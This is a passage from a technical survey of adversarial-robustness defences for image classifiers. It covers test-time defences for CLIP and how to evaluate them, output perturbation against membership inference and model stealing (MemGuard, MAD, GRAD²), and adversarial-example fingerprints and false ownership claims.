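The copies recover 0.005 of the score for "Netherlands" and 0.020 of the score for "Belgium". Adding seven times these amounts to the attacked scores puts "Belgium" first. The defence then rescales the embedding, which doesn't change the order. The defended model is right only because the evaluator attacked the picture. A real attacker would have had no reason to attack it, since CLIP was already wrong without an attack.

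To test this explanation, Su and Balogh varied the attack on six datasets, using 4,000 pictures from each:

| Attack | Average accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 81.36% |
| Untargeted, 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
| Untargeted, stopped as soon as the label changes | 54.13% |
| Pushes the embedding away from its starting point, without using a label | 37.51% |
| Targeted at a wrong label | 35.44% |

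A targeted attack pulls the embedding towards a chosen wrong label. Reversing the attack moves the embedding away from that label but doesn't show which other label is correct. The drop from 81.36% to 35.44% supports the explanation, as does the second row, where a stronger attack does less damage. A budget of 127.5/255 is enough to turn every picture the same grey, so an accuracy of 88.74% must come from a flaw in the attack.

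When the attack stops early, robust accuracy still exceeds clean accuracy on DTD, a dataset of textures (49.73% compared with 38.46%), so some information about the label still gets through. Su and Balogh's report that robust accuracy no longer exceeds clean accuracy once the attack leaks less therefore isn't quite true of this attack. The targeted attack gives the more credible figure for an attacker who doesn't know of the defence. That figure is well above the 0.21% of undefended CLIP, so ATAC's accuracy doesn't come only from a leaked label.

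Higher accuracy with an attack than without one is a warning sign of the leak. Evaluators can also run a targeted attack, which many real attackers would prefer because they want a particular wrong answer.

### Attackers who know of TTC or ATAC

Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on TTC in an appendix, but give no results for it. Su and Balogh tested each defence against two attacks designed around how it works. On another set of six datasets, with a budget of 4/255, the stronger attack reduced TTC's average accuracy from 16.46% to 1.28% and ATAC's from 76.67% to 7.21%. The results for the individual datasets give slightly different averages, such as 79.67% and 7.71% for ATAC.

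Su and Balogh call the robustness that remains after the attack "nontrivial" and treat the attack's longer running time as an advantage of ATAC. The attack took 0.65 seconds per picture against ATAC and 0.15 seconds against TTC, but such a small difference would deter almost no attacker.

ATAC compares more favourably with adversarial fine-tuning. Fine-tuned networks have no separate defence to hide, so ordinary PGD already attacks the whole system. On the same six datasets, the best fine-tuned version averages 7.6% accuracy under PGD, about the same as ATAC against an informed attacker. But it labels only 34.1% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 57.3% for ATAC. An owner choosing between the two would probably prefer ATAC, but both robustness figures are too low to rely on, and a stronger attack could lower either.

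### Stronger noise as a test for attacks

Other teams have tried to improve the test that decides when to intervene. In *FPT-Noise*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that false stability separates clean from attacked pictures poorly, especially when the classes are similar. They measure the drift at two noise levels, 4/255 and 32/255, and treat a picture as attacked if the difference between the two measurements is large. The defence also sets the strength of its counterattack for each picture, so the owner doesn't have to choose a number of steps to suit the attack. They report 56.86% average accuracy on 16 datasets under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255, compared with 0.07% for undefended CLIP. The attackers in these tests had CLIP's weights but did not know about the defence.

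*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) examines how drift changes as the noise grows. Attacked pictures drift slightly less than clean ones under weak noise, as Xing and colleagues had found, but much more under strong noise. This reversal also occurs with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and changes to colour or geometry, but it largely disappears in adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Malik and colleagues infer that an ordinary attack leaves the embedding in a small, fragile region, where a weak perturbation has little effect but a stronger one moves it out.

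Strong noise can therefore undo part of an attack by itself. Uniform noise of up to 48/255 restored much of CLIP's accuracy on attacked pictures, whereas noise of 4/255 did not help. Malik and colleagues also use the drift under strong noise to decide whether to apply another defence. Gating TTC in this way raised its average of clean and robust accuracy on eight datasets from 65.7% to 71.4%. These results come from attacks that targeted CLIP's own loss and not the gate. An attacker who knew about the gate could try to change the label while keeping the drift small.

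Two months later, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, used the drift to set the strength of the correction as well. Their defence computes

```
r = (drift under strong noise − drift under weak noise) / drift under weak noise

noise scale = 0.03 + 0.042 · r
```

If a picture's embedding drifts by 0.2 under weak noise and 0.6 under strong noise, r is 2 and the noise scale is 0.114. The defence adds Gaussian noise of that scale to several copies of the picture, averages their embeddings, then moves the original embedding towards this average and beyond it. Whether it intervenes depends on the sum of r and a measure of how much CLIP's probabilities change under slight changes to the picture's geometry. The second measure helps with weak attacks, which are often hard to distinguish from clean pictures using r alone.

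On 12 datasets, robust accuracy stays at about 60% for every attack budget from 1/255 to 16/255. The designers state that the attack comes before the defence and "does not observe the defensive intervention". That assumption probably explains why accuracy doesn't fall as the budget grows. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can make every change possible at 1/255 and many others, so one who knows about the defence should benefit from the larger budget. An attacker who doesn't know about it uses the larger budget to make a bigger shift, which the defence can detect and correct more easily.

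### Several views, and a backdoor for the defender

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, also published in June, keep TTC's basic step but apply it to both the picture as it arrived and a randomly altered copy. Their defence, MAC, pushes the embedding of each version away from its original position. It then measures how far each embedding moves under a further random alteration and uses that distance to set the strength of the counterattack, so that a version that seems little affected by an attack changes less. Finally, it averages the two versions' scores.

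On ten datasets, under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, MAC kept 45.2% accuracy and TTC 6.8%. When Kim and Um attacked MAC with full knowledge of how it works, using BPDA, its accuracy fell to 17.5%. They point out that TTC again did worse, at 2.4%. But two other defences, R-TPT and MTA, scored 36.2% and 29.8%. These comparisons show little about which defence is most robust, because Kim and Um built the attack for MAC and not for the other defences.

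*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents the newest of these defences, which uses a backdoor, usually an attacker's method. A backdoor is a hidden connection in a network that makes it produce a chosen output whenever a particular trigger appears. The owner of a CLIP model can plant a backdoor whose trigger is the change that adversarial perturbations cause inside the network.

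To build the trigger, the owner attacks 1,000 pictures and averages the resulting changes in the activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. The owner keeps only the part of that average that lies in directions clean pictures hardly use, which gives a trigger direction t. For the response, the owner chooses an output direction y that clean pictures also hardly use, based on an arbitrary phrase such as "a white teapot". One small change to a layer's weight matrix W then connects the two:

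```
W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²
```

For an activation h, the new term adds y · (t·h) / ‖t‖² to the layer's output. If h has no component along t, the output doesn't change. The designers give t length 5 and y length 40, so each unit of h along t adds 8 units along y. A component of 0.25 therefore adds 2.0 to the response, slightly more than the alarm threshold of 1.93.

Only flagged pictures go through the second stage. Two gradient steps push the embedding away from its current position, as in TTC, and a third moves the activations back towards those typical of clean pictures. The first two steps matter most, raising average robust accuracy on 16 datasets from 22.3% to 52.3% at an attack budget of 1/255. Clean accuracy is 61.1%, compared with 63.6% for undefended CLIP. R-TPT does about as well, with 51.2% robust accuracy and 63.3% clean accuracy, but takes nearly six times as long on an even mix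 of clean and attacked pictures.

Robust accuracy is slightly above clean accuracy on two of the 16 datasets, possibly because of label leakage. On ImageNet, however, the defence does no worse against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones, so most of its gain there must come from something other than leakage.

The main tests again assume an attacker who doesn't know of the defence. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows of it and tries to mislead the edited network without triggering the alarm. Accuracy fell from 39.6% to 27.2%. This attack doesn't account for the second stage, where the owner perturbs the picture. An attacker who targeted that stage too might lower accuracy considerably further.

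The results with informed attackers are as follows:

| Defence | Attack budget and data | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 4/255, six datasets | 16.46% | 1.28% |
| ATAC | 4/255, the same six | 76.67% | 7.21% |
| MAC | 4/255, ten datasets | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| Backdoor probe | 1/255, ImageNet | 39.6% | 27.2% |

Readers cannot rank the defences from these rows, because the budgets, datasets and attacks differ. For ATAC, MAC and the backdoor probe, the people who designed the defence also designed the attack. Croce and colleagues found in 2022 that such attacks were often too weak, so the figures in the last column may still be too high.

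TTC is the only one of the four defences that other teams have attacked in the work described here, and each of those teams was proposing a rival or an addition to it. Reported accuracies on attacked pictures differ even when the attacker doesn't know of the defence. At 4/255, Xing and colleagues measured 20.63% on 16 datasets, and Kim and Um measured 6.8% on ten. Wang and colleagues measured between 0.0% and 0.6% under AutoAttack, depending on the type of dataset. Malik and colleagues report 65.7% for TTC without their gate, but that figure is an average of clean and robust accuracy. Accuracy on attacked pictures must therefore have been at least 31.4%, since clean accuracy can't exceed 100%.

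Some of this spread comes from different datasets and attacks. The number of counterattack steps may explain more of it, since Kim and Um used TTC's default settings, while Xing and colleagues had increased the steps for this budget. But the gap remains in a closer comparison, on four datasets of pets, flowers, food and cars with ten PGD steps at 1/255. The original results average 47.0%, while Wang and colleagues measured 27.5% for the same defence, apparently on the same version of CLIP. A model's owner can't tell from these figures how well TTC would work on their own pictures, even against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

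## Perturbations aimed at privacy attackers and model thieves

The defences for CLIP perturb a picture, or its embedding, so that the owner's own network labels it correctly. An owner can also perturb its network's outputs to mislead someone else's model. Many companies return a confidence score for every class when a customer sends in a picture. A customer can feed those scores into a model of their own, either to find out which pictures the owner trained on or to train a copy of the classifier. The owner then has the attacker's usual task of fooling a model whose weights it can't see, so it optimises the perturbation on a substitute and relies on it transferring to the customer's model.

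### MemGuard

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a picture tries to find out whether it was in a classifier's training set. If the owner trained the classifier on scans of cancer patients, a positive answer reveals that the person in the scan had cancer. The attack works because networks tend to give higher confidence scores to pictures they were trained on. The attacker trains a second classifier to predict "member" or "non-member" from the first classifier's scores.

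Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, proposed adding noise to the scores to fool this second classifier. Their attacker can only query the service, but knows about the defence. The owner doesn't know which classifier the attacker uses, so it trains a membership classifier g of its own, which reads a list of scores s and returns the probability that the picture is a member. The owner then looks for a random way of choosing the noise n:

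```
minimise:  | average of g(s + n) − 0.5 |

with:   the top label of s + n the same as that of s
        average of ‖n‖₁ ≤ ε
        every score in s + n at least 0, and their sum equal to 1
```

Here ‖n‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the scores. It can't exceed 2, because moving all the probability from one class to another changes two scores by 1 each. The owner aims for 0.5, a coin toss, because an attacker who knew that the noise always reversed the verdict could reverse it back.

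MemGuard solves this approximately in two phases. Phase I finds the smallest noise r that makes g return about 0.5 without changing the top label. The search changes the logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities, so the result is always a valid list of probabilities. It uses gradient descent to minimise the sum of three terms: the distance of g's output from 0.5, a penalty if another class overtakes the top one, and the size of the noise. It increases the weight on the third term tenfold after each success and keeps the last solution that worked.

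Phase II keeps the noise within the budget on average. The owner adds r with probability p = ε/‖r‖₁, or always if this exceeds 1, and otherwise returns the true scores. If the owner chose afresh for every query, an attacker could send the same picture many times, see both sets of scores and work out from their frequencies which was true. The owner therefore derives the random choice from a coarse version of the picture, so the same picture always gets the same answer.

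In a simplified example, every member gets a top score of 0.90, every non-member gets 0.55, and g returns 0.5 when the top score is 0.70. A member's scores might be (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). Phase I changes them to (0.70, 0.19, 0.11), at a distance of 0.40. With a budget of 0.30, Phase II makes this change three times out of four. Raising a non-member's top score to 0.70 takes a distance of only 0.30, which is within the budget, so the owner always changes non-members' scores.

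Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on one image dataset, CH-MNIST, which contains 5,000 pictures of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, in eight classes. Half of the pictures in each test were members, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Without a defence, the five attacks were 58.4% to 63.3% accurate. MemGuard reduced all five to 50% with an average distance of about 0.7. One of the attacks used a random forest, so the noise transferred to a very different type of classifier from the neural network g. A rival defence that combines several classifiers also reduced the attack to 50%, but it changed 18.3% of the labels.

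### Attacks that need only the label

MemGuard never changes the top label, and the label alone reveals something about membership. An attacker who knows the correct label can guess "member" if the classifier is right and "non-member" if it is wrong. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the accuracy of this gap attack is

```
1/2 + (accuracy on training pictures − accuracy on new pictures) / 2
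```

The CH-MNIST classifier correctly labelled 99.0% of its training pictures and 72.0% of new ones, so the gap attack should be about 63.5% accurate. That is about as accurate as the best attack Jia and colleagues tried on the undefended classifier, and MemGuard's noise cannot reduce it.

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, re-tested MemGuard on its two other datasets, which hold location check-ins and hospital records instead of images. Their attacker trains a substitute classifier, applies MemGuard to it, and learns from the defended scores how much confidence in the correct label suggests membership. The attacker then uses these thresholds on the real service. The table gives attack accuracies in per cent:

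| Attack | Location30, no defence | Location30, MemGuard | Texas100, no defence | Texas100, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack from the MemGuard tests | 81.1 | 50.1 | 74.0 | 50.3 |
| Gap attack | 68.7 | 68.7 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Confidence in the correct label, with relearned thresholds | 76.3 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 74.1 |

Song and Mittal attribute the original results to weak adaptive attacks. Jia and colleagues had tested one attacker who rounded the scores to one decimal place and another who adversarially trained the attack classifier, but neither learned from the outputs of a fully defended substitute. In the simplified example, an attacker who has learned how MemGuard behaves knows that only members get a score of 0.90. The attacker can label pictures with that score as members and all others as non-members with 62.5% accuracy, although g returns nearly 0.5 on average for non-members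 and about 0.6 for members.

In the re-test, however, relearning the thresholds improved on the gap attack's accuracy by only 0.4 points on Location30 and not at all on Texas100. MemGuard therefore hid most of the information these attacks could use from the scores, apart from whether the label was right. Its evaluation was wrong to count an attack accuracy of 50% as success, because anyone could get 69% or 74% from the labels.

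An attacker who sees only labels can learn more by perturbing the picture. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) measure how far a picture is from the decision boundary and guess that it was in the training set if the distance is large. In the three-coordinate classifier from the first section, the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) has a score of 0.4 and lies 0.4/√6, or about 0.16, from the boundary in a straight line. An input with a score of 0.8 lies twice as far away, so an attacker who measures the distance can work out the hidden score. The relationship is looser in deep networks, but the attack still worked about as well as one that reads the scores.

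To measure the distance, the attacker searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation using labels alone. They start from a random picture that the classifier gets wrong and move along the boundary towards the target picture. A simpler version adds random noise to the target many times and counts how often the label stays the same. Another shifts or rotates the picture slightly, which works especially well if the owner trained the network on shifted copies.

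Against an undefended MNIST classifier, the gap attack was 53.2% accurate, an attack on the scores 55.7%, and the boundary attack 57.8%. MemGuard reduced the attack on the scores to 50.0% and left the other two unchanged. On undefended CIFAR-100, the boundary attack reached 88.0% and the attack on the scores 88.1%, and MemGuard can't affect the labels that the boundary attack uses. The boundary attack took about 2,500 queries per picture, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues priced at 25 cents. An owner could limit queries, but an attacker could open several accounts, and some versions of the boundary attack beat the gap attack with fewer than 100 queries.

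Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the gap attack as a check on any defence of this kind. If an attack that uses the scores does clearly worse than one that needs only labels, the defence has hidden information from the score-based attack without removing the leak. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) also says that masking the scores may not give enough privacy.

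An owner who wants to stop label-only attacks has to change the training. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only very strong regularisation, which keeps the weights small, and differentially private training consistently reduced the leak. Differential privacy limits how much any single picture can influence the finished network. Both methods lowered accuracy on new pictures, though private training lost much less accuracy when it started from a network trained on public data. The attacks also benefited from small training sets and heavy overfitting. All became less accurate as the training set grew, so a well-trained commercial classifier might leak considerably less.

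### Turning the thief's gradient

A model thief sends pictures to the owner's service and trains a copy on the answers. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) used 50,000 queries with ordinary photographs, which need not resemble the owner's training data. The copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.0% accuracy reached 78.7%, and the copy of a classifier for 256 kinds of object with 80.0% accuracy reached 74.6%.

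Unlike a membership attacker, the thief uses the scores to compute gradients. At each step, the thief changes the copy's weights in the direction

```
u = sum over classes k of  y_k · g_k
```

where y_k is the score that the owner returned for class k, and g_k is the direction in which the copy's weights must move to make that class more likely. If the owner returns altered scores ỹ, the thief's step changes direction. Orekondy and colleagues choose the scores that maximise the angle between the original step and the altered one, so they call the method maximising angular deviation, or MAD. The scores must remain valid probabilities within a distance ε of the true ones.

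For example, take a copy with just two weights, which currently gives "cat", "dog" and "fox" a probability of one third each. Let the three directions be (2, −2), (0, 3) and (−2, −1). The owner's true scores are (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), so the thief's step is

```
0.80 · (2, −2) + 0.10 · (0, 3) + 0.10 · (−2, −1) = (1.40, −1.40)
```

MAD first finds the class that would turn this step the most if it had all the probability. "Dog" would turn it by 135° and "fox" by 108°, so MAD moves the scores towards "dog" until it has used its budget. With a budget of 0.36, the scores become (0.64, 0.28, 0.08), so a customer still gets the label "cat", but the step becomes (1.12, −0.52), about 20° from the original.

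The owner doesn't know the thief's weights, so it computes the directions on a surrogate network. A randomly initialised surrogate worked best. On MNIST, MAD reduced a copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the accuracy of the owner's model fell by less than one point. On CUB200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the owner's by two points.

These effects are large for a change of direction that appears modest. When Orekondy and colleagues gave the owner exact knowledge of a copy's weights on CIFAR-10, perturbing the scores by a distance of about 1 turned the step by 24.9° on average. A step turned by that much still moves 91% as far in the original direction. The average step turned by more than 90°, and so made the copy worse, only at the maximum distance of 2.

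### GRAD² and a common direction

MAD's changes for different pictures can cancel out, since one may push a weight up and another push it down. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, choose a direction z in advance and push every step that way:

```
choose ỹ to maximise:  z · ( sum over classes k of  ỹ_k · g_k )

with ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ε, and ỹ a valid list of probabilities
```

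The GRAD² defence sets every coordinate of z to 1. This choice is arbitrary, but z is the same for all pictures, so the pushes add up.

This problem has a simple exact solution. Each class has a value to the owner of v_k = z · g_k. The owner moves ε/2 of probability to the class with the highest value, taking it from the classes with the lowest values first. In the example, "cat", "dog" and "fox" have values of 0, 3 and −3. With the same budget of ε = 0.36, the owner adds 0.18 to "dog", taking 0.10 from "fox" and 0.08 from "cat". The scores become (0.72, 0.28, 0), and the thief's step becomes (1.44, −0.60). The step's coordinates sum to 0.84, compared with 0.60 for MAD and zero without a defence.

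GRAD² also takes less computation than MAD, which calculates a separate gradient for every class. GRAD² obtains all the values v_k together, using about as much computation as three extra passes through the surrogate. The difference matters when a classifier has hundreds of classes.

Mazeika and colleagues tested thieves who had pictures from much the same classes as the owner's. These are the accuracies in per cent:

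| Dataset | Owner's classifier | Copy, no defence | Copy, MAD | Copy, GRAD² | Copy, GRAD² with average distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 87.4 | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0 | 64.5 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 63.5 |
| CUB200 | 81.4 | 59.7 | 50.4 | 45.9 | 58.2 |

In the MAD column and the first GRAD² column, the owner gives up one point of accuracy. GRAD² does better than MAD on all three datasets, though only slightly on CIFAR-100, but the thief still gets a fairly good CIFAR-10 classifier. In the last column, where the scores stay close to the true ones, the defence hardly affects the copy.

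Mazeika and colleagues also gave the owner an advantage that a real service might lack. They trained the surrogate on the thief's queries and assumed that the thief sent them all before training the copy. The owner of a busy service wouldn't know which queries came from the thief, and would have to keep updating the surrogate as new queries arrived.

### What honest customers lose

The owner can't tell a thief from an honest customer, so everyone gets altered scores. Each percentage point of accuracy lost gives one more customer in a hundred a wrong label. Customers who use the scores themselves can lose much more. For example, a doctor who sends uncertain cases to a colleague would need to know whether a score of 0.6 means a 60% probability. On MNIST, MAD had to move the scores by an average distance of 0.95 to bring a copy below 80% accuracy, which shifts nearly half of the total probability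 to the wrong classes.

This loss may not show up in a model's accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an owner could make all the scores nearly equal, which would preserve every label but destroy most of the other information. Reverse Sigmoid, an earlier defence, preserved accuracy well but preserved the other information poorly.

Thieves can also discard the scores and train on labels alone. Orekondy and colleagues found that, with no defence, this reduced a copy's accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but by as much as 23.4 points on CUB200. When they tested a version of MAD that keeps the top label, as MemGuard does, a thief who used only labels recovered up to the full accuracy of an undefended copy. Ordinary MAD still reduced this thief's accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10. That protection must come from queries on which the owner returned a wrong label, because correct labels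 would have given the thief the same training data as an undefended model.

GRAD² did better in a similar test. Copies trained on labels alone usually had higher error rates than copies trained on the altered scores, although the reverse was true when the owner used a very large budget. A thief can train both copies and keep the better one, so the owner should report the protection against that copy. More recent thieves may not need scores at all, since *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes an attack designed for services that return only labels, and tests it against MAD.

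Some owners try to spare honest customers by altering only the answers to suspicious queries. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) proposes giving wrong answers mainly for pictures unlike the training data. A thief whose pictures resemble that data can avoid many of the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, such a thief got a copy with 89.6% accuracy when the owner gave up one point of accuracy, compared with 83.6% under GRAD². *Isolation and Induction* (2023) criticises output perturbation for requiring extra computation and reducing accuracy, and builds the defence into the classifier's weights instead.

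*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviews more than 100 papers on model stealing and concludes that many defences can be fooled or work only under particular conditions. It distinguishes preventing theft from detecting it. Detection may let the owner prove afterwards that a competitor's model is a copy, but it doesn't stop the theft.

### Adversarial examples as fingerprints

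To recognise a copy of its model, an owner needs pictures that the copy labels unusually. Adversarial examples are good candidates because they depend on the position of a particular network's decision boundary. The owner keeps a set of them secret, sends them to a suspect's service and counts how many answers match those of its own model.

In *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) perturb training pictures with FGSM and keep both those that the network now gets wrong and those that it still gets right although they are close to the decision boundary. They then fine-tune the network until it labels all of these pictures correctly, which moves the boundary slightly around the ones it had got wrong. The result is a watermark rather than a fingerprint because the method changes the network instead of using its existing boundary.

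The suspect's network counts as a copy if it makes few errors on these pictures. If a coin toss decided whether an independent network got each picture right, the network would make 40 or fewer errors on 100 pictures only 2.8% of the time. But the correct answers are the true labels, so an independent network with adversarial training could also get most of them right and be mistaken for a copy. In tests on MNIST, the mark survived some pruning (deleting weights) and some further training.

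*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) leaves the network unchanged. The owner picks two classes and uses gradient descent to find an image just to one side of the network's boundary between them. An adjustable margin controls the image's distance from the boundary.

The three-coordinate classifier shows why the margin matters. Suppose a thief takes its weights and trains further, so that the formulas become

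```
owner:            2a   −     b +  c − 0.7
copy:             2.1a − 0.9 b +  c − 0.7
unrelated model:  a    −     b + 2c − 0.2
```

All three label the original input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) correctly. The table gives their scores at two possible fingerprints, where a negative score is an error:

| Fingerprint | Owner | Copy | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.39, 0.31, 0.19) | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
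| (0.35, 0.35, 0.15) | −0.20 | −0.13 | 0.10 |

The first fingerprint is so close to the owner's boundary that the thief's extra training removes it. The second survives in the copy, and the unrelated model still labels it correctly. If the owner moved the second fingerprint much further from the boundary, the unrelated model would make the same error.

IPGuard's fingerprints mostly survive fine-tuning and pruning, because the thief starts with the owner's weights and changes them only a little. They are much less reliable if the thief trains a new network on the service's answers, as in the attacks that MAD and GRAD² are designed to disrupt. The new network can give the same labels as the owner's on ordinary pictures but have a different boundary elsewhere.

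Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this case. They train two groups of networks, one on the owner's answers, as a thief would, and one independently on the true labels. They then look for a perturbation that fools the first group and not the second, and score each candidate by

```
conferrability = (share of copies fooled) × (1 − share of independent networks fooled)
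```

A picture that fools 90% of the copies and 20% of the independent networks scores 0.72. One that fools 95% of the copies and 90% of the independent networks scores only about 0.10, because it does little to distinguish the two groups. On CIFAR-10, these fingerprints separated copies from independent networks perfectly, scoring 1.0 on a standard measure where earlier fingerprints scored 0.63. They still worked after fine-tuning, pruning and retraining on the owner's network's outputs, including with a different architecture. But the owner has to train many networks to make them, and the result depends on whether the real thief behaves like the simulated ones.

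### False ownership claims

A fingerprint test usually relies on the accuser being honest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2023) examines dishonest accusers, who want to make a competitor's independently trained model look stolen. The accuser needs images on which their own model and the competitor's make the same error, and an ordinary transfer attack can find them.

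In the example, a dishonest accuser who owns the first classifier can use a budget of 0.2 to move the input to (0.3, 0.4, 0.1). Their own classifier then scores −0.4 and the unrelated model scores −0.1, so both are wrong in the same way. The accuser doesn't need to see the other model's weights, because both scores rise with a and c and fall with b. An honest owner who followed the procedure of Lukas and colleagues would test the input on independent networks and discard it, but a dishonest one can skip this test or train independent networks to find perturbations that fool them too.

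Liu and colleagues report that such claims succeeded against every scheme they tested that fit their general description of an ownership test, and against Amazon's Rekognition service. A judge could require accusers to register their fingerprints before the competitor releases its model. This stops them from optimising against the finished model, but transferable perturbations often work on networks trained later.

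A judge could also generate the fingerprints or repeat the check on independent networks. The judge would need access to the accuser's model, a good deal of computation, and networks varied enough to resemble an honest competitor's. Adversarial training by the competitor would make false claims harder, but a thief could use the same training to weaken genuine fingerprints.

*FIT-Print* (2025) attributes part of the problem to tests that only check whether two models give similar outputs, since many different agreements can then count as evidence. It instead requires the fingerprint to reproduce a specified signature, which gives a dishonest accuser fewer ways to succeed by accident or by choosing convenient images. The accuser can still optimise towards the signature on their own networks, so the protection depends on such a specific pattern transferring poorly to an independent model.
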